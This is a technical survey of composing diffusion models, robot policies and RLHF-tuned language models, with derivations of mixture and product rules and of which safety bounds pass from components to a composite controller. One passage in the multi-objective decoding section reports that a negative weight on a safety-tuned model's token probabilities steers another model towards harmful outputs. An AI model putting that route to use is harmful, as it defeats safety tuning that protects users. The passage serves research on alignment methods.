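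*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) derives weights for arbitrary functions of several models' densities, and for added rewards. The samples closely matched the correct distributions for Gaussians, and the paper also tests the method on models of handwritten digits. Neither test shows whether the weights stay manageable for large images.

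### When the product is the wrong target

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* attributes failed compositions to the sampler rather than the model. But even a perfect sampler cannot fix a composition whose product distribution is not what the user wants.

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two image models. One always puts a single object in the lower left, and the other always puts a single object in the upper right. An image with both objects has zero probability under each model, and therefore under their product. Dividing by an unconditional model of single-object images does not change this.

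They therefore use a different definition of success, called projective composition. The user names a feature for each component, such as the pixels around one location or the style of a painting. The composition is projective if each feature has the same distribution in the composite as in its own component. The composite can then contain images that no component would produce.

The construction that achieves this uses a background distribution $p_b$:

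$$\hat p(x) \propto p_b(x)\prod_i\frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}.$$

The formula works if each component changes the distribution of only its own set of coordinates, leaving the rest as in the background, and all these sets are independent. Suppose the background is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, component 1 moves the first coordinate's mean to 3, and component 2 does the same to the second coordinate. The formula gives a Gaussian centred at $(3,3)$ with variance 1 in each coordinate. The plain product of the two components would be centred at $(1.5,1.5)$ with variance one half, so neither coordinate would have mean 3.

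Under these conditions, ordinary reverse diffusion is exact. Noise acts on each coordinate separately, so combining the noised components gives the same distribution as adding noise to the combination. Dividing by the background removes the sharpening because each coordinate counts only once. The components cannot conflict because no two of them change the same coordinate.

Bradley and colleagues tested the theory by composing up to nine CLEVR positions in three ways:

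- With single-object models and an empty background, composition worked for several objects and then deteriorated. The conditions hold only approximately here, since objects cast shadows and can hide one another.
- With the same models and a background of images containing one object at a random position, composition failed completely, and many attempts produced no objects at all.
- With cluttered training images of one to five objects and a cluttered background, composition could go beyond five objects, with visible artefacts at high numbers. This is close to the set-up of Liu and colleagues and helps to explain their success. Among many random objects, the unconditional model behaves almost like an independent background.

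A further theorem extends the result to abstract features. If the conditions hold after some smooth, invertible change of variables, the formula still gives the right distribution, even if that change is unknown. But reverse diffusion is guaranteed to sample from that distribution only if the change is a rotation or reflection. Otherwise, the composite can change abruptly as the noise falls, even when every component changes smoothly.

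Models of yellow objects composed well with models of blue, cyan and magenta objects, but not with models of brown, grey, green or red ones. Yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the image's blue channel, where blue, cyan and magenta objects resemble the background. The theorem implies that the correct composite exists for all these pairs, but more sophisticated samplers, which alternate denoising with correction steps, also failed on the pairs that composed badly.

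*From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the related objection that Feynman–Kac correctors can't repair a badly chosen target by reweighting. If one model has learned only shapes and another only colours, a product with one weight per model includes the shape model's arbitrary predictions about colour. The paper instead proposes setting the weights separately for each factor, so that each model influences the factors it has learned. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) similarly uses Gaussian approximations of concepts, with weights that differ by dimension.

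In the superposition method, "and" instead means looking for samples that are equally likely under each model. For $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, only the point 0 meets this condition, whereas the product is spread around 0. Two methods for "and" may therefore target different distributions, and a higher success rate for one does not necessarily mean that it samples more accurately.

### Composed policies for robots

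A diffusion model can also generate robot movements. Given the robot's sensor readings, it turns noise into a short sequence of actions like those in its training demonstrations. *PoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines such models by adding their scores while the robot is running. The models may use different sensors and training data, as long as their outputs cover the same actions over the same number of steps.

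They combined three kinds of information for tasks with a spatula, knife, hammer and wrench:

- Across domains, they multiplied policies trained on simulation, human demonstrations and real-robot data, with camera images, point clouds or touch as input.
- Across tasks, they combined a general tool-use policy with the same policy conditioned on one task, using the guidance formula to favour that task.
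- For behaviour, they multiplied a policy by $\exp(-c)$, where the cost $c$ penalises jerky movements or leaving the workspace. This makes violations less likely without ruling them out.

Wang and colleagues report that, in simulation and on a real robot, composition improved success rates by 20 per cent over policies trained on one source of data and policies trained on all the data pooled. The pooled policies are the more informative comparison, because a single-source policy also has less data to learn from. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) also combines distributions at test time, for policies based on diffusion or on flow models, a related kind of generator.

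The product is exactly justified only when the conditions are independent. *PoCo* gives the example of a policy for lifting pancakes and a cost for smoothness. Two policies that control the same movement in different ways are not independent in this sense. Suppose one grasps a tool at position $-1$ and the other at position 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their product is a narrow Gaussian centred at 0, where each policy's density is about $\exp(-50)$ of its peak. Rescaling the product to integrate to 1 removes any sign of how small these densities are, so the composite policy reliably reaches for a point that neither component would choose.

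## What does composition mean for language models trained with a KL penalty?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually tune it to earn a reward, often a score from a second model that has learned which responses people prefer. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard objective includes a KL penalty for departing from the model as it was before tuning, called the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$, tuning maximises

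$$E_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Text generation meets the theorem's conditions

The soft-maximum theorem for agents that choose actions assumes deterministic transitions, no discounting and tasks that differ only in their final rewards. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a problem of this kind. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because appending a token leads to only one new state, and the reward comes only when the response is complete. The KL penalty on whole responses equals the expected sum of the penalties at each token, so $\beta$ is the temperature and the reference model is the reference policy.

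Since nothing random happens between tokens, one can also treat the whole response as a single action. The optimum is then the Boltzmann policy, applied to whole responses:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising a response's reward by 0.2 makes it 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula from the control theory of Todorov and Kappen to RLHF.

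### Either reward: a mixture of responses

Suppose developers tune several models from the same reference model, with the same $\beta$ but different rewards $r_k$. If the composite reward is the soft maximum $\beta\log\sum_k w_k\exp(r_k/\beta)$, substituting it into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \sum_k w_k Z_k(x)\,\pi_k(y|x).$$

This is a mixture of whole-response distributions. A program can sample from it by picking one model per prompt, with probability proportional to $w_k Z_k(x)$, and generating the entire response with that model.

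To generate the same mixture token by token, the program has to change each model's share as the text grows. After a partial response $s$, the share of model $k$ is proportional to $w_k Z_k(x)\,\pi_k(s|x)$, where $\pi_k(s|x)$ is the probability model $k$ gives to the text so far. With fixed shares, the program could start a response in the style of one model and finish it in the style of another.

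The constants $Z_k(x)$ are a practical obstacle because, as with composed controllers and diffusion models, the tuned models alone do not determine the shares.

A mixture is also a poor way to get responses that are both helpful and harmless. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that a mixture's expected accuracy is the weighted average of its components' accuracies. The same holds for any test that judges each response on its own. If 60 per cent of one model's responses and 40 per cent of another's are both helpful and harmless, then so are 50 per cent of an equal mixture's responses.

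### Average reward: a product of responses

Developers who want both qualities usually average the rewards, with weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to 1. The optimum is then the normalised geometric mean of the response distributions:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y|x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The unknown constants $Z_k(x)$ cancel in the normalisation. The models must still share one $\beta$, because otherwise each reward's weight is divided by its own $\beta_k$.

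Averaging is exact here because the whole response counts as a single action, whereas averaging the Q-functions in earlier sections was only approximate. It becomes approximate again when a program averages the models' log-probabilities one token at a time.

An example with two-token responses shows why. Both models start with "a" or "b", each with probability 0.5. After "a", the next token is "a" with probability 0.9 under model 1 and 0.1 under model 2. After "b", both models give "a" and "b" equal probability.

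| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Exact composite | Token-level averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

The exact composite generates `a` as the first token with probability 0.375, while token-level averaging gives 0.5. The two models agree on the first token's probabilities, so averaging them there doesn't account for their disagreement after `a`.

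The correct rule multiplies the averaged probability of each next token by the overlap of the models' continuations:

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto O(sa)\prod_k\pi_k(a|s)^{\lambda_k}, \qquad O(s) = \sum_c\prod_k\pi_k(c|s)^{\lambda_k},$$

where $sa$ is the text $s$ followed by token $a$, and $c$ runs over all ways of finishing the response. In the example, the overlap is 0.6 after a and 1 after b, and $0.6/1.6 = 0.375$. The quantity $-\beta\log O$ is the correction that Hunt and colleagues learn for averaged Q-functions.

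The overlap can be small when one model answers a question and the other refuses. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model tuned only for harmlessness refused most prompts, so it scored highest on harmlessness and lowest on helpfulness. That model and a helpful one might begin with the same neutral phrase, and token-level averaging would then favour that phrase even if one model went on to answer and the other to refuse.

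### Measuring and correcting the token-level error

Chan and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They generated 200 completions by multiplying the next-token probabilities from two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They then scored each completion with the token-level product and with the product of whole-completion probabilities. The token-level scores were too high for generic completions such as "a great guy" and too low for "Carl Sagan".

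As a check, they scored the same completions under a prompt that asked for someone who was both a physicist and an author. The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the whole-completion scores and 0.090 for the token-level scores. The test used only one pair of prompts on an old model, but the difference is very large.

The exact distribution is hard to sample from because the overlap is a sum over every possible continuation. Chan and colleagues approximate the distribution with sequential Monte Carlo. This method generates responses in parallel, then weights and resamples them as Feynman–Kac correctors do for diffusion models, but it updates the weights after every token.

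In the two-token example, responses that start with the token "a" get a final weight of 0.6 and the others get a weight of 1, which restores the correct probability of 0.375. Plain importance sampling, which omits the resampling, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the distribution that proposes the tokens.

Chan and colleagues combined either two prompts for one model or two models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, using 10 parallel responses. The combinations generally beat their better component on tasks such as writing database queries, but not on a multiple-choice test. Rules that favour agreement, such as the product and the minimum, did better than averaging probabilities. For these rules, accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation to the exact distribution was closer. The components were general-purpose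 models, so the tests do not show how much the correction would help with separately tuned helpful and harmless models.

### Multi-objective decoding

The best-known method for combining separately tuned models uses the token-level rule without a correction. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call it multi-objective decoding (MOD). They look for the response that is most likely under the reference model among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. For a KL penalty, the solution is the response with the largest product $\prod_k\pi_k(y|x)^{\lambda_k}$. Because searching all responses is infeasible, MOD picks the token with the highest weighted average of the models' log-probabilities at each step.

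This greedy choice can fail even when the models are perfect. If both models in the example started with *a* 51 per cent of the time, MOD would always start with *a*, even though the two most likely composite responses start with *b*. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may reduce performance.

The researchers tested MOD on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, tuned separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, MOD's overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than that of rewarded soups, a method that averages the models' parameters. Retraining for each weighting did better on the trade-off between harmlessness and humour, but it requires 11 tuned models to cover 11 weightings of two rewards, while MOD requires two. Because MOD does not define a distribution to sample from, the researchers could not measure its KL divergence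 from the reference model. Some of its higher reward may therefore come from moving further from that model.

A second test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general preferences. The table lists their weights in that order.

| Model | Reasoning | Maths | Toxic output (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
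| Coding | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.68 |
| Safety | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General preferences | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD, about one third each | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| MOD, 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

Shi and colleagues report that the last combination improves on the coding model by 7.9 to 33.3 per cent on the three ability tests. The largest gain is in maths, where both larger components still score higher than the combination. When the weights were nearly equal, the coding score fell below those of all three components.

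These models also had different starting points, and the coding model had no reward-based tuning. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) covers part of this case. When the penalty applies to several reference models, the optimum is their weighted geometric mean, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. So a product of models with different reference models can still be the optimum of a well-defined problem.

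Some of the weights can also be negative, as long as they all sum to 1. With weights of 5 on a helpful model and $-4$ on a safer one, the harmlessness score fell from $-8.26$ for the helpful model alone to $-14.88$. Anyone who can read the token probabilities of a safety-tuned model can therefore use them to steer another model towards harmful outputs, without tuning an unsafe model.

### Adding value functions

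Carleton and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small value model for each reward to estimate the eventual reward from a partial response. At each step, the program takes the reference model's most likely tokens and multiplies the probability of each by $\exp(\sum_k\lambda_k V_k/\beta)$, where $V_k$ is the estimated value of the text with that token added.

The accuracy of the sum depends on which policy the values describe. Expected rewards under one fixed policy add exactly, as they do with successor features, but values under the reference model can be too low for text that leads to rare, good responses. To correct this, Carleton and colleagues retrain each value model on responses generated with its previous version. This brings the values closer to the optimum for each reward, but the sum of optimal values has the same error as averaged Q-functions. In the two-token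 example, that sum would again give a probability of 0.5. Their proof that retraining improves the policy applies to one reward at a time.

In the tests, Carleton and colleagues' method offered better trade-offs than MOD and rewarded soups, and it matched or exceeded retraining on the 7-billion-parameter model. A larger language model also judged pairs of responses, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the table shows how often it preferred the method's responses.

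| Compared with | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| Rewarded soups | 67.5% | 62% |
| One model that reads the weights in its prompt | 35.5% | 62% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a result of 56.5 per cent is compatible with no difference. The researchers also kept retraining the value models until their method earned more reward than the baselines on the test prompts, at a similar or lower KL divergence. This favours their method in the reward comparisons.

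Other recent designs change how the program combines the objectives:

- *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces fixed weights with the worst-case weights for each block of text, to protect the objective that is doing worst. This takes less than 4.5 per cent more time than comparable decoding methods. It beat equal weights with up to ten objectives, but both methods did worse as the number grew.
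- Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, score candidate continuations for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They normalise the scores within each batch, because a reward model's scale is arbitrary and would otherwise change the effective weights. Their method had the best balance of six decoding methods, with a score of 0.797.
- *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes a small safety-tuned model with another model for the first few tokens, after which the other model continues alone. Six tokens were enough for most pairs, but one mathematics model began by refusing and then complied, so the paper uses 20 tokens for it.

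In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on only one of them. This is a reason to keep the objectives separate. Retraining a language model on the score from a jointly trained reward model could inherit this problem, but retraining on a weighted sum of scores from separate reward models would avoid it.

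### How close are tuned models to the optimum?

The composition formulas assume that each component is the exact optimum for its reward. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested this on four models tuned by RLHF or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$, the optimal model satisfies

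$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the last factor is about 58, so the optimal model would favour the preferred response even if the reference model assigned the other response 50 times the probability.

The four real models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 40 to 42 per cent of pairs, or 53 to 54 per cent after adjusting for length. The optimum would have done so in 73 to 99 per cent (the median over a range of values of $\beta$), which is 19 to 59 percentage points more. The models date from 2023 or early 2024, so newer ones may differ.

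A model can earn nearly the optimal reward and still have these errors. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that a model that meets the same KL limit as the optimum and earns almost the same expected reward must be close to the optimum in KL divergence. But this divergence gives little weight to responses that the model rarely produces. A product of two models depends on those responses, because each model must assign accurate probabilities to text that the other would write.

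Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect components by $2\exp(C)L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any response's log-probability and $C$ limits how far the models are from the reference model. Errors add up over a response, so an error of 0.01 per token could reach 5 over 500 tokens, which would make the bound at least 10. The bound also assumes that the program samples from the whole-response product, which MOD does not do.

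Some training programs do not optimise the assumed objective. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that several open-source projects compute the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), all but one of the configurations studied gave biased gradients. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, leads to a different optimum from that of the assumed objective, even with its penalty. Multiplying models tuned with GRPO therefore does not generally give the optimum for their average reward.

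Other developers leave out the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training runs that succeeded without one. But composition requires the penalty, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Response 1 has a reward of 1 in task A and $-1$ in task B, and response 2 has the reverse. Of responses 3 and 4, one has a reward of one half in both tasks and the other has a reward of 0 in both. Without a penalty, the optimal model for task A always gives response 1 and the optimal model for task B always gives response 2, regardless of which of responses 3 and 4 is better. The better of those two has the highest average reward, but no rule that uses only the tuned models and the reference model can identify it.

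## Which safety bounds pass exactly from the parts to the whole?

A safety certificate is a proof that a controller started from specified states stays out of certain others, or a verified bound on how often it enters them. For example, a certificate might show that each of a robot's component controllers enters a stairwell in at most 1 per cent of runs. The mixing rule gives the composite controller's behaviour one step at a time, but a certificate covers whole runs. In general, a controller that combines safe components step by step can follow paths that are unlikely under all of them. This does not happen in the linearly solvable class, because the probability of each whole path under the composite is also a weighted average of its probabilities under the components.

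### A mixture of whole paths

Replacing $E_p[z(x')]$ in the optimal control law with $\exp(q(x))\,z(x)$, its value at interior states, gives

$$u^*(x'|x) = p(x'|x)\,\exp(-q(x))\,\frac{z(x')}{z(x)}.$$

Multiply them along a path from $x_0$ to a boundary state $x_T$. The desirability of each state in between appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves

$$P^*(\text{path}) = P_p(\text{path})\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{t<T} q(x_t)\Big)\,\frac{z(x_T)}{z(x_0)},$$

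where $P_p$ is the path's probability under the passive dynamics. The same formula with $z_k$ gives the path probability $P_k$ of component $k$. On the boundary, $z(x_T) = \sum_k w_k z_k(x_T)$. Substituting this sum gives

$$P^*(\text{path}) = \sum_k \frac{w_k z_k(x_0)}{z(x_0)}\,P_k(\text{path}) = \sum_k m_k(x_0)\,P_k(\text{path}).$$

The composite controller's distribution over whole paths is thus a mixture of the components' distributions, with weights $m_k(x_0)$ that depend only on the starting state $x_0$. Picking component $k$ with probability $m_k(x_0)$ and running it alone to the end gives the same distribution over paths.

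The composite recalculates its shares at every step and the simulator picks a component only once, but the two are consistent by Bayes' rule. If an observer sees the simulator's path but not its pick, and updates the probability of each component after every step, the same cancellation makes the probability of component $k$ at $x_t$ equal to $m_k(x_t)$. In the corridor with $w = (1, \exp(-2))$, task A's share is 0.881 at state 2. A step right has probability 0.25 under task A and 0.75 under task B, so Bayes' rule lowers task A's share to 0.711, the value found earlier for state 3.

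Probability theorists call this reweighting of a random process Doob's h-transform. For random walks without running costs, *The Poisson formula for groups with hyperbolic properties* states that the map from a suitably normalised function to its path distribution is affine, which is the mixture property. *At the Edge of Criticality* (2016) writes out the cancellation for transition weights that need not sum to 1, such as $p(x'|x)\exp(-q(x))$, so it covers running costs. In continuous time, *Analytic Bridge Diffusions for Controlled Path Generation* (2026) shows that the end state follows a mixture with the same shares used to combine the controls.

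Other ways of mixing controllers preserve less. *Lifted Schrödinger Bridges for Gaussian Mixture Endpoints* averages the components' forces, weighting each by its component's probability given the current state and time. This reproduces the mixture's distribution at each moment, but it need not reproduce the distribution over whole paths, because the starting point can give information about the component that the current state does not. A bound on the probability of being in a forbidden region at a given time therefore passes to the composite, but a bound on the probability of ever entering the region may not.

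### Events and expected harm

Let $A$ be any event that the path decides, such as entering a forbidden state or running for more than 100 steps. With non-negative weights,

$$P^*(A) = \sum_k m_k(x_0)\,P_k(A) \;\le\; \max_k P_k(A).$$

If a robot enters the stairwell in 1 per cent of runs under task A and 3 per cent under task B, no composite of the two with non-negative weights enters it in more than 3 per cent. With shares of 0.881 for A and 0.119 for B, the exact figure is 1.2 per cent. One certificate per component therefore covers every such composite, including those chosen after the components were verified.

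The exact average is sometimes much more informative than the maximum. From state 2 of the corridor, task A's controller visits state 3 with probability 1/3, and task B's visits it with probability 1 because it must pass through state 3 to reach exit 4. The maximum is therefore 1, but the composite visits state 3 with probability $0.881/3 + 0.119 = 0.413$.

The average also gives a bound when one component has no certificate. If nothing is known about task B's use of the stairwell, the composite enters it with probability at most $0.881 \times 0.01 + 0.119$, or 12.8 per cent.

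If $H$ assigns an amount of damage to each path, the composite's expected damage is also the weighted average of the components' expected damage, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The designer may choose $H$ after solving the tasks, because the optimisation does not use $H$.

A bound on a measure of harm other than the expected value may hold for every component but fail for their mixture. Suppose one component always causes damage of 1, and another causes damage of 2 in a quarter of runs and none in the rest. Each component causes average damage of 1 over its worst half of runs. An equal mixture averages 1.25 over its worst half, because that half contains all the runs with damage of 2 and the rest of it is runs with damage of 1. The variance of the damage can also exceed that of every component.

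### Control cost

The expected total control cost of a run equals the KL divergence between the controlled and passive path distributions. *Diverse Motion Customization via Control-based Dynamic Optimization* (2026) gives the continuous-time version, where this divergence is the expected quadratic energy of the control.

For a mixture of paths, the divergence satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_p) = \sum_k m_k(x_0)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,P_p) - \sum_k m_k(x_0)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,P^*).$$

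The last sum is never negative, so the composite's control cost is at most the weighted average of the components' costs. The difference measures how much an observer could learn from a path about which component a simulator would have picked. If all the components produce the same paths, the difference is zero.

In the corridor, each component has a control cost of $\log 2 = 0.693$ from state 2. Each exit identifies the component with certainty, so the saving is 0.365, the largest possible with shares of 0.881 and 0.119. The composite's control cost is therefore 0.328. Adding the expected final cost, $0.119 \times 2 = 0.238$, gives the composite's total of 0.566 from earlier.

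A limit on average energy use therefore passes from the parts to the whole. It does not limit the energy of a single run.

### Comparison with the passive dynamics

A further bound requires no certificates for the components. It comes from an interpretation of costs as removal rates. *Stochastic Optimal Control in Continuous Space-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Wiegerinck, van den Broek and Kappen, 2012) interprets a running cost as the rate at which the uncontrolled system is removed. In discrete time, the system survives a step in state $x$ with probability $\exp(-q(x))$ and the final state with probability $\exp(-f)$. These are valid probabilities if no cost is negative.

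By the path formula, $z(x_0)$ is then the probability that the passive system survives to the end. The optimal controller reproduces the passive paths conditional on survival. Task A's controller, for example, reproduces the passive walks that leave through exit 0. *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014) treats this conditioning on the exit as a case of Doob's transform.

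Conditioning on something that has probability $z(x_0)$ can multiply the probability of another event by at most $1/z(x_0)$. Therefore

$$P^*(A) \;\le\; \frac{P_p(A)}{z(x_0)} = \exp(v(x_0))\,P_p(A).$$

For the composite in the corridor, the factor from state 2 is $1/0.568 = 1.76$. Paths that leave through exit 0 have no costs, so they attain this factor. The probability of leaving through that exit rises from 0.5 under the passive walk to 0.881 under the composite.

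This bound is useful when the passive system is already fairly safe and the cost-to-go is low. If the uncontrolled system enters a forbidden state once in 10,000 runs and the cost-to-go is 5, the controlled system enters it in at most 1.5 per cent of runs. At a cost-to-go of 10, the factor exceeds 22,000, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. With a temperature $\lambda$, the factor is $\exp(v(x_0)/\lambda)$, so a low temperature weakens the bound. The bound doesn't help with a hovering aircraft that falls when its motors stop, because its passive dynamics are unsafe.

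Composition can also create negative final costs, such as $-\log 2$ at an exit that has zero final cost in two tasks with weights of 1. The factor must then be the largest boundary desirability divided by $z(x_0)$. The composite final costs stay non-negative if the component costs are non-negative and the weights sum to at most 1.

### States that every controller avoids

A designer can rule out a state $x$ by giving it an infinite running cost in the problem the components share. Then $\exp(-q(x)) = 0$, so $z_k(x) = 0$ for every component, and no component's controller enters $x$. A weighted sum of zeros is zero, so every composite avoids $x$ too.

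The controllers also avoid any state that inevitably leads to a forbidden one, since the passive system cannot avoid forbidden states from there either. The designer does not have to identify these states by hand.

For example, suppose state 3 of the corridor is forbidden by an infinite running cost. Task A's desirability at state 2 falls from one half to one third, so its cost-to-go there rises from 0.693 to 1.099, and its controller now always steps left from that state. A finite running cost of 5 at state 3 would leave a 0.2 per cent chance of entering it. Task B has no solution from state 2, because its only route passes through state 3. Its desirability at state 2 is therefore zero, and it contributes nothing to any composite there.

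Every component with a positive weight must include the constraint. If one component omits it, that component has positive desirability in the forbidden state, and so does the weighted sum. Forbidden exits likewise need an infinite final cost in every such component.

To avoid an unwanted outcome with certainty, the controller must also be able to reduce its probability to zero, however random the system is. In the continuous corridor, task A's force of $\sigma^2/(4-x)$ grows without limit as the system approaches the wrong exit. A real motor has a maximum force, so a controller that uses one cannot give the same guarantee.

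### What the certificates must cover

The path mixture identity holds for one starting state at a time, so every component with a positive share needs a certificate from that state. A bound averaged over random starting states is not enough. Suppose a robot starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Component A fails in 20 per cent of runs from room 1 and never from room 2, while component B does the reverse. Each fails in 10 per cent of runs overall. If A has a share of 0.9 in room 1 and B has the same share in room 2, the composite fails in 18 per cent of runs.

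The same failure can occur when an agent chooses actions and the environment is random. If chance moves the robot to one of the two rooms after the run has begun, the numbers are unchanged. The risk-seeking objective of Bhole and colleagues does not prevent this, because the path mixture then holds under the artificial transition probabilities, but the robot moves according to the real ones. In a deterministic environment, the identity holds for the robot's actual paths.

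The components must also be exactly optimal for the shared model, because the cancellation relies on the linear Bellman equation. A safety filter, which overrides unsafe commands, usually leaves a controller no longer exactly optimal for that model. Song, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, mix controllers that already satisfy safety constraints and then filter the result again.

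A mixture of optimal components can exceed a bound that each component meets if the shares are wrong. With both exits of the corridor free, each component takes four steps on average to leave from state 2, but a fixed half-and-half mixture takes six. If every step causes one unit of harm, the mixture exceeds the components' bound by 50%.

### Changing the weights during a run

Some designs change the weights while the system is running. The hierarchy of Saxe and colleagues, for example, fits new weights whenever control returns from a higher level. After each change, the rest of the run is a mixture of the components' paths from the state just reached, so the certificates must hold from that state.

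Certificates from the original starting state can fail badly. Suppose states 1 and 3 of the corridor are a contaminated room and a clean one, and a robot must not visit both in the same run. From state 2, each component controller visits both with probability one third. If the robot follows task A's controller until it reaches state 1 and then switches to task B's, it is certain to visit both. A certificate for task B computed from state 1 would have shown this, provided the calculation included the robot's earlier visit to the contaminated room.

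If every component has at most a 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden state from any reachable state, each change of weights adds at most 1 percentage point to the total probability. After ten changes, the bound is 11 per cent. With infinite-cost constraints, the bound is zero from every state where the task still has a solution, so it stays zero after any number of changes.

### Negative weights

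Negative weights arise naturally when the new task is to avoid something. Take the corridor solution in which both exits are free, which has desirability 1 everywhere, and subtract half of task B's solution. The result is

$$z(x) = 1 - 0.5\,z_B(x) = 1 - x/8.$$

This combination solves a valid problem in which exit 4 has cost $\log 2$ and exit 0 has cost 0. At state 2, $z = 0.75$, so the either-exit controller's share is 1.333 and task B's controller's share is $-0.333$.

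The path identity still holds but is no longer an average. From state 2, the either-exit controller leaves through exit 0 with probability 0.5, and task B's controller never does. The composite does so with probability $1.333 \times 0.5 = 0.667$, because discouraging one exit pushes the system towards the other. If exit 0 led to a hazard, the composite would be more likely than either part to reach it.

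A weaker bound still holds, in which the probability of an event is at most the largest component probability multiplied by the sum of the positive shares, which here gives exactly 0.667. The comparison with the passive dynamics also holds, because it depends only on the composite's own costs, and it gives the same figure, $0.5/0.75$. Infinite-cost constraints still hold too, since subtracting zero from zero leaves zero.

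The bound on control cost fails. The either-exit controller has no control cost, and task B's controller has a control cost of 0.693 but a negative weight, so their weighted average is $-0.231$. The composite's control cost is 0.057, which exceeds this bound.

### Guarantees of reaching a goal

Lower bounds pass in the same way as upper bounds. With non-negative weights, the probability of any event under the composite is at least its smallest probability under any component. If every component finishes within 100 steps in at least 99 per cent of runs, so does the composite.

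Reaching a particular goal is different, because the other components usually steer toward other goals. Suppose one controller reaches goal A in 99 per cent of runs and another reaches goal B in 99 per cent. Their composite reaches one of the two goals in at least 99 per cent of runs, but it may almost never reach goal A if the first controller's share at the start is small.

Wiegerinck and colleagues illustrated the difference by simulating two firefighters who started at position 0, with fires at $-1$ and 1. The temperature was 1, and ending at the same fire added a cost of 2. The components were the four ways of assigning the firefighters to the fires. In the simulated run, the firefighters did not commit to a fire until about 60 per cent of the time had passed, and then went to different fires.

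The path mixture gives the probability of that ending in advance. By symmetry, the four assignments have shares proportional to 1, 1, $\exp(-2)$ and $\exp(-2)$ at the start, so the firefighters end at different fires in 88 per cent of runs. Every component brings each firefighter to a fire, so the composite does too. But in the other 12 per cent, both go to the same fire and nobody reaches the second fire.

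## How can safe parts make an unsafe whole, and what prevents it?

The path-mixture bound in the previous section holds for controllers that solve the same linearly solvable problem and are mixed in the correct state-dependent shares. Other combinations can be more dangerous than any of their parts, even if each part is exactly optimal and meets its own safety bound.

### Averaging can favour a collision

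A robot has a pillar straight ahead. Policy 1 is more likely to pass it on the left and policy 2 on the right, and each hits it with probability 0.19. The table compares two ways of combining the policies.

| Action | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Equal mixture | Averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.242 |
| Straight, into the pillar | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.515 |
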